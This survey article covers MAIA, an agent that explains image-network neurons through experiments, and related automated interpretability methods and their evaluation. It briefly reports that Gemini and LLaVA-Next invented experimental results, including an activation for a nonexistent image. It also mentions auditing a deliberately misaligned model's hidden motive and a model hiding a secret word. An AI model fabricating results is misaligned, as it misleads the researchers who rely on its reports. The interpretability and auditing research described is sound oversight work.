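# How MAIA was received in automated interpretability research

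## What is MAIA, and what did its authors report?

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, is a software system that explains the inner parts of image-recognition networks by running experiments on them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (MIT CSAIL) presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. MAIA uses a general-purpose vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) to examine what makes part of a network respond, propose a reason, write code to test it and give a short explanation. This is a form of automated interpretability, the use of AI models to produce, and often to score, explanations of neural networks.

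### Neurons, features and explanation by hand

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each one outputs a number, its activation, which varies with the input. Some neurons in image models respond to things a person can name. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes one that responds to grass near animals but not to grass on its own, and another that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

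However, a network can recognise something without having a single neuron for it. OpenAI researchers noticed that CLIP, the company's model for linking images with text, could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but they never found a "San Francisco" neuron. They suspected that the information lay in some direction across the activations as a whole. Researchers therefore also talk about features, which are patterns in a network's activations that respond to some property of the input and may be spread over many neurons. To extract features, they often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split another network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. The MAIA paper studied neurons, but its method only needs a component that returns a number for each input, so in principle it applies to SAE features too.

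To explain a neuron, people usually start with its top-activating examples, the dataset inputs on which it responds most strongly, and write down what they have in common. This is slow. Hernandez and colleagues had three people describe each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, producing some 60,000 descriptions. The examples are also not quite enough, because images that activate the same neuron tend to share several properties, and finding out which one matters takes an experiment. When the MAIA team asked eight interpretability researchers to work neurons out experimentally, the median neuron took seven rounds of interaction and the hardest took 39.

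MAIA followed two earlier systems from the same group. Hernandez and colleagues trained one of them, MILAN, on descriptions they had collected from people. MILAN describes a neuron by captioning the highlighted regions of the 15 images that activate it most. For a set of regions $E$, it picks the caption $d$ that maximizes $\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$. The first probability measures how well the caption fits these regions, and the second measures how common the caption is across neurons. Subtracting the second term penalizes vague captions that could apply to many neurons.

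Unlike MILAN, the language-only agent in *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) ran experiments. It chose its own inputs to more than 2,000 test functions and updated its description of each function based on the outputs. The best version beat non-interactive methods but still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

### The bow-tie neuron, step by step

MAIA applies that experimental loop to images. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4V as the backbone, the general-purpose model that does the reasoning. GPT-4V receives documentation for a set of Python functions, then a prompt with the task and instructions to list hypotheses, write code to test them, read the results and revise the list.

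The functions belong to two classes, `System` and `Tools`. `System` wraps whatever is under study. Given some images, it returns the neuron's activation on each, along with a copy of the image in which only the region that activates the neuron most stays bright. `Tools` contains functions for running experiments. One fetches the 15 images from the ImageNet validation set that activate the neuron most. Another generates new images from text with Stable Diffusion, and a third edits images on instruction with InstructPix2Pix. Other functions describe or summarise images by calling a fresh copy of GPT-4V without access to the hypotheses, and one logs results for use in later rounds.

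One of the paper's examples is a neuron that responds to bow ties. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA first fetches the images that activate the neuron most, which show people in formal dress and close-ups of chins and necks. It then writes down that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties, all of which fit the images. A one-pass labeller, which writes its explanation from a fixed set of evidence, would have to pick a label at this point.

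To distinguish between the candidate hypotheses, MAIA next writes a Python function that generates or edits images so that one element changes. It then passes the images to `System` and reads the activations. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raises the neuron's response. MAIA also places bow ties in different settings, on a child and on a pet, to check whether the neuron responds to the tie or the wearer. After each round, GPT-4V revises its hypotheses and either writes another experiment or gives its final answer, which consists of a short label and a longer description.

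MAIA's original code required each experiment to fit inside a single function, and a later experiment could not reuse variables from an earlier one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a later agent, built on MAIA's interface, that removed this restriction.

### How the authors scored the labels

Nobody knows the true explanation of a neuron in a trained network, so Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether a label predicts the neuron's behaviour on new images. Each neuron had one label from MAIA and one from MILAN. A quarter of the neurons also had a label from a human expert who had used MAIA's tools.

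1. A copy of GPT-4 turned each label into seven image prompts that should excite the neuron and seven unrelated ones that should not. For the label "intricate masks", a Venetian mask would go in the first group and a red bus in the second. Three labels gave a pool of 42 prompts.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 took each label in turn and chose from the whole pool the seven prompts that best matched it and the seven that matched it least.
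3. An image generator, DALL-E 3, drew the pictures, and the authors recorded the neuron's average activation on each group.

A good label should produce high activations in the first group and low ones in the second. Pooling the prompts also helps catch incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to both trains and dogs, but one method labels it "trains". A dog picture from another method may then be placed in that label's second group, where it will activate the neuron and worsen the label's score.

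The authors noted that the procedure mainly distinguishes between labelling methods, and is informative only if those methods supply relevant prompts. If every method misses a neuron's response to dogs, the pool contains no dog pictures and all the labels look fine. A high score therefore shows only that a label did better than its competitors, and the label may still be wrong. The test also doesn't measure how the neuron affects the rest of the network. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, criticise both MAIA and OpenAI's earlier neuron explanations for this omission.

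### Results on real and synthetic neurons

The authors sampled 100 neurons from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, a standard image classifier; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and CLIP's image encoder. In an appendix, they also compared MAIA with CLIP-Dissect, an automatic labelling method that runs no follow-up experiments. The table gives the neurons' average activation on images that should excite them according to each method's labels. Higher is better, and values are comparable only within a row.

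| Vision model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models, and the authors described it as often on par with the experts. MAIA and CLIP-Dissect were nearly level on ResNet-152 and CLIP, where CLIP-Dissect's labels were slightly better for picking images that barely activate the neuron (1.14 against MAIA's 1.33 on ResNet-152, 1.55 against 1.75 on CLIP). When the authors rescaled each neuron's activations by its typical peak, MAIA came out marginally ahead on both models. MAIA had a clear lead over CLIP-Dissect only on DINO, and most of that lead came from a single layer, where MAIA's labels averaged 6.31, MILAN's 3.50 and CLIP-Dissect's 0.81. The results are therefore good evidence that labels made with experiments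 improve on MILAN's, but rather thin evidence that they improve on those of CLIP-Dissect, the stronger one-pass method.

In a smaller study with real photographs, crowd workers read a label and then picked which of four sets of images strongly excited the neuron; guessing would give 25%. With MAIA's labels, they were right 78.5% of the time on ResNet-152, 67.4% on DINO and 65.2% on CLIP. With MILAN's labels, they were right 66.0%, 48.0% and 57.2% of the time. The experts' labels did best on every model, at 85.5%, 81.2% and 69.6%, so "on par" seems a little generous, at least for human readers and real images.

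To test labels against a known correct answer, the authors built 85 synthetic neurons. Each combines an object detector with an image-segmentation model and responds to a concept the authors chose. Some respond to one thing, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two things, such as trains or instruments, or to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true concept beside two competing labels and chose the closer match. They preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's in 73% of trials and experts' labels to MILAN's in 83%. They split almost evenly between MAIA and the experts, choosing MAIA in 53% of trials.

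The test on synthetic neurons is the paper's firmest evidence of accuracy, because the right answer is known, but it covers easy cases. The authors note that real neurons also respond to edges, or to the spoke-like pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels. Synthetic neurons of this kind cannot imitate either, because the detector they rely on can only handle concepts that it can find and outline.

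### The dog-breed experiment

Another way to evaluate a label is to test whether it is useful. The authors used ResNet-18, a small classifier, trained on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear against a particular kind of background. The test pictures change these pairings, so a network that has learned to recognize the backgrounds instead of the dogs will make mistakes. With all 512 neurons in its final layer, the classifier scored 0.731 on the test pictures.

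The authors first used a standard statistical method to narrow the 512 neurons to the 50 most informative. MAIA then ran experiments on each of the 50 and kept 22 that appeared to respond to a single breed regardless of background. A simple classifier trained on only those 22 neurons, using the same skewed data, scored 0.837. Classifiers trained on 22 neurons chosen at random from the 50 averaged 0.705, and one trained on 22 chosen by the statistical method scored 0.757. That last score rose to 0.865 when the authors used balanced data, in which breed and background are not correlated. MAIA's selection came within 0.028 of that result without balanced data.

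The most informative comparison may be with GPT-4V used as a one-pass labeller, which saw fixed example images and ran no experiments. It selected 23 neurons, and the resulting classifier scored 0.690, worse than the original network. MILAN also selected 23, and its classifier scored 0.786. Since MAIA runs on GPT-4V too, its advantage here is unlikely to come from GPT-4V alone. The comparison covered only one network and one dataset, though, and the dataset's images came from a slightly older version of the image generator MAIA used in its experiments. MAIA's test images therefore probably matched the data more closely than they would have matched ordinary photographs.

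In a more exploratory trial, the authors had MAIA examine an ImageNet classifier's outputs to find kinds of image it handles badly. According to MAIA's output, for instance, the classifier was likely to get black labradors wrong, which suggests a bias towards yellow ones. The authors say the trial found only broad categories of failure.

### Limits the authors reported

Rott Shaham and colleagues reported that MAIA shows confirmation bias, sometimes settling on its first hypothesis against the evidence, and draws conclusions from too few images. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any of the real examples had, then stopped experimenting and wrote an overly specific label based on that one picture. MAIA was instructed to update its hypotheses only when activations rose above those of earlier experiments, which may have made this worse. The image-describing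 functions, which call a fresh copy of GPT-4V, were meant as a partial remedy for confirmation bias.

The image tools also introduce errors. InstructPix2Pix sometimes removes the wrong object or changes too much of the picture, and Stable Diffusion handles requests such as a flagpole without a flag poorly. If an edit meant to remove a bow tie leaves it in place, the resulting activation doesn't show the effect of removing it. The authors therefore told MAIA to phrase edits as replacements, such as replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt, but errors persisted. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 improved the labels, so the authors concluded that the tools limited MAIA more than its ability to use them did.

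That conclusion holds only for a capable backbone model. The authors also tried the open model LLaVA-Next and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both tended to copy the sample code in the documentation instead of designing experiments, and both sometimes made up results. After one test with a dog on grass, Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat on grass, though no such image existed.

The authors said that MAIA, even with GPT-4V, needs a person to supervise it and catch such mistakes, and that it adds to human oversight without replacing it. They also warned that a network may still have a fault even if MAIA finds none.

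## How did OpenAI and Anthropic automate explanations, and how reliable were they?

In May 2023, a year before MAIA appeared, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled each neuron in one pass, without running experiments. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to score the explanations, and researchers have since criticised the scores at least as much as the explanations.

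### Explain, simulate, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, ran three steps on each neuron.

1. GPT-4 receives excerpts of text that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation written beside each token (a word or piece of a word). It writes a short explanation. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the excerpts were the top 20 out of 50,000.
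2. In a separate session, GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some other text. It predicts, or simulates, the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The news site The Decoder quoted one of GPT-4's explanations, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Suppose a neuron with an explanation like this responds only to the word "film", and the test sentence is "The actor left the film early". The activations below are invented.

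| | The | actor | left | the | film | early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Writing $a_i$ for the real activations, $s_i$ for the simulated ones, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ for their averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}} = \frac{42.7}{\sqrt{53.3 \times 85.3}} \approx 0.63.$$

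The explanation loses marks because it is too broad and wrongly predicts a response to "actor". But if the sentence had been "The plumber left the film early", the same explanation would have scored a perfect 1. Being too broad lowers the score only if the test text contains a word for which the explanation wrongly predicts a response.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether the neuron matters to GPT-2's output. Bills and colleagues therefore tried ablation scoring, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed. An explanation scores 1 if the predictions stay the same, and 0 if the simulated values do no better than holding the neuron at its average. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and the correlation score agreed with it reasonably well, so they mostly used the correlation.

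### Mostly low scores

The project covered all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI said in its summary that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in layer 10 averaged only 0.147, even on a test set that included the neurons' top-activating text. Human explanations were still better than GPT-4's.

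OpenAI listed several reasons to be cautious about these explanations. A neuron may respond to many unrelated things, or to something people have no word for, in which case no short explanation can describe it accurately. The explanations also cover only what activates a neuron, not its effect on the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might help GPT-2 capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences. Since the explanations describe correlations in ordinary text, even one with a high score could fail on unusual text.

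Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. OpenAI said it ultimately wanted models to form, test and refine hypotheses as a human researcher would, which is roughly what MAIA later did for vision models.

### Two harder tests

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring explanations. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations, by their count, scored at least 0.8, and treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on every input the explanation describes and on no others.

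For the "all" part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence using each one. For the "nothing else" part, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the explanation. They then checked the sentences by hand and removed the bad ones.

Neurons activated on only 64% of the inputs that their explanations described (the precision), and the explanations covered only 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons (the recall). The combined F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. For instance, a neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

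This is a strict test, because any activation above zero counts. OpenAI's score gives more weight to strong activations, so some of the errors may be faint responses of little importance. Still, the simulation score was no guide to which of these explanations were accurate: its correlation with F1 was −0.1. (All 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation.)

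Huang and colleagues traced the mismatch to the problem in the plumber sentence. OpenAI computed each score on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is half wrong, but the score drops only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is $1-(1-p)^5$, or about $5p$ for small $p$. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, the error would go undetected about 99.95% of the time.

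In their second test, the researchers checked whether a neuron causally represents the concept in its explanation. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", copied the neuron's activation, and inserted it into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the output should change to 2001.

Huang and colleagues also applied this test to groups of neurons, using explanations about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 explanations changed the output about as well as choosing them at random, though explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the concept worked far better on every task, so the layers did contain neurons with the right effects, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor way to find them. A strong effect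 required hundreds of neurons, and changing a single neuron was not enough on any task, which suggests that explaining neurons one at a time was part of the problem.

They also doubted that English is precise enough for explanations. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to", and it isn't clear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. They suggested using a formal language, such as a programming language, instead.

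The low precision in the first test supports the MAIA paper's argument for running experiments. A one-pass labeller has evidence about "2001" only if its examples happen to include it, whereas an agent can write a sentence containing "2001" and read the activation. But MAIA intervenes only on inputs. It doesn't overwrite the neuron's activation and check whether the network's output changes, so a MAIA label could pass the first test and still fail the second.

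### Anthropic's switch from neurons to features

OpenAI also had evidence that neurons were poor units to explain. Bills and colleagues searched for directions across a layer's activations that GPT-4 could explain well, alternating between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. In layer 10, these directions had an average explanation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Some of this gain was to be expected because the search optimised the score directly.

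Anthropic used SAEs to find features instead. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split the 512 neurons of a very small language model into 4,096 features, and had Claude 2 label them. They noticed that a neuron which responds to several unrelated things can look as if it has a single meaning when one sees only its top-activating examples. For each feature, they therefore gave Claude 49 examples:

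- ten of the strongest activations
- two from each of 12 weaker bands
- five chosen at random
- ten in which the top-activating tokens appeared in other contexts

Claude also received a list of the tokens that the feature makes most and least likely to come next, and eight worked demonstrations by people.

In a new session, Claude used the label to predict activations on 60 further examples, and the researchers scored the predictions by rank correlation. Features scored significantly higher than neurons. One of the authors also rated features higher without knowing which were which, giving them a median of 12 on a scale up to 14, compared with 0 for neurons.

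Bricken and colleagues also tested features' effects to some extent. Claude used each label to judge whether the feature promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This test is weaker than Huang and colleagues' second test, but it checks the label against something other than the feature's inputs.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained SAEs with up to 34 million features. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations. Its predictions were again more accurate for the features. Opus also used a rubric to rate how well the text that activated a feature matched the feature's description. For four features with simple meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, all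 the strongly activating text matched well. Weaker activations were less specific. For example, the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

However, this rating covers only one of the two errors in Huang and colleagues' first test. It shows whether text that activates the feature fits the description, which they called recall. Templeton and colleagues said they found it harder to measure the reverse, whether the feature activates on all text that fits the description. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature activated on the opening of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

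Their evidence on causal effects was stronger. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held a transport infrastructure feature at five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. But they picked these features by hand, so the results don't show how often an automatic label for a random feature would pass such a test.

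### Good scores for random networks

Simulating activations token by token is too expensive for millions of features. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features. Its own open-source pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The savings came partly from simpler scoring. In detection scoring, a model uses the explanation to pick out the excerpts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the correct tokens are marked in each excerpt. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five such methods. One of them, intervention scoring, assesses explanations of what happens when researchers change a feature's activation, and it yielded explanations for features that the other methods had missed.

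Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, then tried the pipeline on models with random weights. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of the same models. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and the results overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

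Scores fell to near chance in a control where the researchers replaced the numerical code for each token with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, so the method didn't give everything a high score. With consistent codes, even a random network passes on some of the structure of its input text, which an SAE can pick up. The features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract, but the fuzzing scores didn't reflect this.

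Many of the explanations for random networks may therefore be correct. If a feature responds only to the word "file", the label "the word 'file'" should score highly. But a high average score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues were careful not to claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they recommended routinely comparing results against random networks.

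Anthropic had seen the same problem in 2023. Heap and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity* as finding that automated scores separate trained from random one-layer models well, but that paper's appendix reports a higher median score for the random model. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to the large number of single-token features, which are easy to label. Other measures did favour the trained model. Its features scored higher when single-token features were excluded, human raters also gave them higher ratings, and Claude's guesses about which tokens the random model's features promoted were no better than chance.

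### Models that put activations into words

Anthropic continued to work with features in 2025, when it used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to show that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes for a couplet before it begins the second line. A person or a model still had to interpret each feature from its top-activating examples. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) presented a method that skips this step.

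A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first takes all the activations at one layer for one token, as a list of numbers $h$, and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the list, producing $\hat h$. Anthropic trains both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible, and reports the fraction of variance explained,

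$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average list. Its NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The idea resembles OpenAI's simulation score, since a description counts as good if another model can recover the numbers from it. But here it serves as the training target, and the description covers the network's state at one moment instead of what a single neuron or feature does in general.

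Anthropic has used NLAs in safety audits of its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor with an NLA, but without access to the training data, found a deliberately misaligned model's hidden motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% using other tools.

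Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. They edited a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" so that it referred to a mouse, then converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations changed the rhyme about half the time.

The descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's description named a specific source that wasn't in the text. Such false claims were common and didn't become rarer with training, although claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific details. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for independent evidence. It also considers that NLAs take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript.

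Other researchers question the training target itself, because a description might pick out the right activations without explaining them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this criticism in its title. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His system's descriptions were enough to find the right activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at identifying what those activations contained. The same paper cites evidence that a model can solve many existing tests of such systems from the conversation alone, without any activations.

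Activation oracles instead answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained them on tasks with known answers, then tested whether they could, for example, recover a secret word that another model was hiding. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question shifted their own oracles' scores by up to ten per cent. A question can also suggest a plausible answer, a risk that NLAs avoid because nobody asks them specific questions.

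*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a label for an SAE feature from the feature's direction alone, with no example text. At its largest setting, its labels agreed with existing ones for 52%, 81% and 56% of features on three test sets. The existing labels, which were also used as training data, came from one-pass labelling of top-activating examples, so agreement with them can't show that the new labels are more accurate.

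In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write example text instead of descriptions. Anyone can check an example by running it through the original network and reading the activations. In batches of eight, the examples activated the intended SAE feature 89% of the time. But a second model wrote worse labels from these examples than from ordinary text found by searching a corpus. Examples from an NLA did no better. In that comparison, the best way to label an SAE feature without an agent was still to show a model real text that activates it, much as OpenAI had done for neurons in 2023.

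## How have other researchers used and tested MAIA?

MAIA's developers and their collaborators have done much of the later work on it. The most thorough outside test, by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that MAIA's labels predicted neurons' activations less well than labels from simpler and much cheaper methods.

MIT's July 2024 announcement of MAIA quoted one outside researcher, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. He thought scaling up such methods could be one of the most important ways to understand AI systems and oversee them safely. Cost has so far limited how much anyone can scale MAIA itself.

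### Uses of MAIA

At a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Josep Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, including Rott Shaham, presented OpenMAIA, a version based on open-source models.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, used MAIA to name the concepts in their image classifiers. These classifiers turn an image into a short list of concepts and predict from those concepts alone, so a person can inspect what the prediction depends on. The concepts are SAE features, which start out without names. The method adds one feature at a time from a pool of thousands, choosing whichever best explains the cases where the concept-based classifier still disagrees with a conventional one. On three of six image datasets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the classifier's full accuracy, while a dataset of skin lesions required 135.

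The usual way to name such features is to find the text that best matches their images according to CLIP. Stammer and colleagues consider this efficient but likely to miss the boundaries of a concept. An agent can edit an image to check whether a feature responds to colour or to shape. They judge this too resource-intensive for a full SAE dictionary but practical for a few dozen features. They still want a person to check the names, partly because a classifier may rely on a correctly named concept for a bad reason, such as a chance correlation in the training data. They list verifying MAIA's names as an open problem.

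They also argue that MAIA probably identifies meanings more accurately than image-text matching does. The San Diego study is evidence against that, at least for neurons.

### A test on the whole dataset

Rott Shaham and colleagues scored labels using images generated to match them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead tested how well a label predicts a neuron's activation across a whole dataset, including images that activate it weakly or not at all. They expanded the study in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), in which crowd workers assessed labels from five methods for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16.

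The score is a correlation, like OpenAI's simulation score, but it compares the neuron's activation on each image with people's judgements of whether the image fits the label. The researchers had found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) that correlation passes simple sanity checks that many common measures fail. The scores from those measures stay the same even after massive changes to the record of which images contain the concept.

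The correlation is also expensive to measure. Paying people to check all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample doesn't work because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, about 84% of random samples of 180 images will not contain it. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text, to pick the 180 images likely to affect the correlation most. They reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. With three workers per image, the whole study cost $2,160.

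The table gives the average correlation over both classifiers. For the middle column, the researchers used only the workers' ratings to decide whether an image fitted the label. For the last column, they combined the ratings with SigLIP's estimate.

| Method | Ratings alone | Ratings and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 |
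| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but here the researchers limited it to one concept. INVERT picks from a dataset's class labels, and Describe-and-Dissect has a language model describe the top-activating images in one pass. Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were also the top two methods in the smaller 2025 study, with scores of 0.195 and 0.160 when averaged over both ways of combining ratings. MAIA scored 0.125.

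All of these scores are poor. Even a correlation of 0.213 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The scores are poor partly because many neurons respond to several things, which a single concept can't cover. One neuron in ResNet-50, for example, activates on both trains and invertebrates.

*Beyond Top Activations* gives two reasons why MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, the two methods built on large language models, did not beat simpler ones. Both focus on the images that activate a neuron most, so their labels tend to be too specific, and the quality of their labels also varies more. MAIA produced the best label for some neurons, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one in ResNet-50, but labeled others "Undetermined Selectivity". On the first attempt, it returned no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the 100 ViT neurons, and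 the researchers had to run it again.

They ran MAIA on GPT-4o, which is newer than the GPT-4V used in the original paper, so an outdated model doesn't explain the result. They had also tried three open models, which failed to write working code, lost track of images in long prompts and accepted only one image at a time.

### How a label can pass one test and fail the other

The researchers used an automated comparison to choose their five methods. As in the MAIA paper, MAIA scored higher than MILAN on both classifiers (0.140 versus 0.092 on ResNet-50, and 0.150 versus 0.019 on ViT). But in the MAIA paper's own test, MAIA also came close to human experts, which seems hard to reconcile with a correlation near 0.1. The difference comes largely from which images each test includes.

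Suppose a neuron activates equally on all 100 dogs in a dataset and on nothing else. Twenty of the dogs are poodles, and a method labels the neuron "poodle". MAIA's test compares activations on images that match the label with activations on images that don't, such as poodles and buses. The neuron activates on every poodle and no bus, so the label looks perfect even though it leaves out the other 80 dogs. A competing label of "dog" wouldn't reveal the problem. It would add labradors to the pool of prompts, but GPT-4 would leave them out of both groups because they are neither the best nor the worst matches for "poodle".

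The correlation counts all 1,000 images. The neuron activates on a fraction 0.1 of them, the label fits 0.02, and both are true of 0.02. The correlation measures how far that overlap exceeds the 0.1 × 0.02 expected by chance, relative to the two standard deviations:

$$\rho = \frac{0.02 - 0.1 \times 0.02}{\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9}\,\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}} = \frac{0.018}{0.3 \times 0.14} \approx 0.43.$$

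The 80 other dogs lower the score because the label wrongly predicts that the neuron won't respond to them. A label that is too broad also gets a lower score. If 400 of the images show animals, "animal" scores about 0.41, although it fits every image that activates the neuron.

Researchers usually label a neuron to learn when it activates, and the correlation is the better test for that purpose. A label like "poodle" is misleading about when the neuron activates, though it is still useful for finding an image that will activate it.

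### Did the study favour the winner?

Oikarinen and Weng had themselves created the two leading methods, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. But they and their co-author on the study, Kulkarni, had also helped create Describe-and-Dissect, which did little better than MAIA.

A more serious concern is that the winning version of Linear Explanations learned its labels from the estimates of SigLIP, which was also used in the evaluation. SigLIP scored the automated comparison, chose the images that workers saw, and contributed to the scores in the table's last column.

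That last contribution can be large. The researchers estimated that workers are wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose two of three workers say that an image fits a label. If the probability before anyone rated it was $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

$$\frac{0.77\,\pi}{0.77\,\pi + 0.23\,(1-\pi)}.$$

When the study used ratings alone, it set $\pi$ to 0.05 for every image, which gives a result of 15% here. If $\pi$ is instead SigLIP's estimate for the image, and that estimate is 0.9, the result is 97%. The same ratings can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, and images on which SigLIP is confident will tend to support labels learned from SigLIP.

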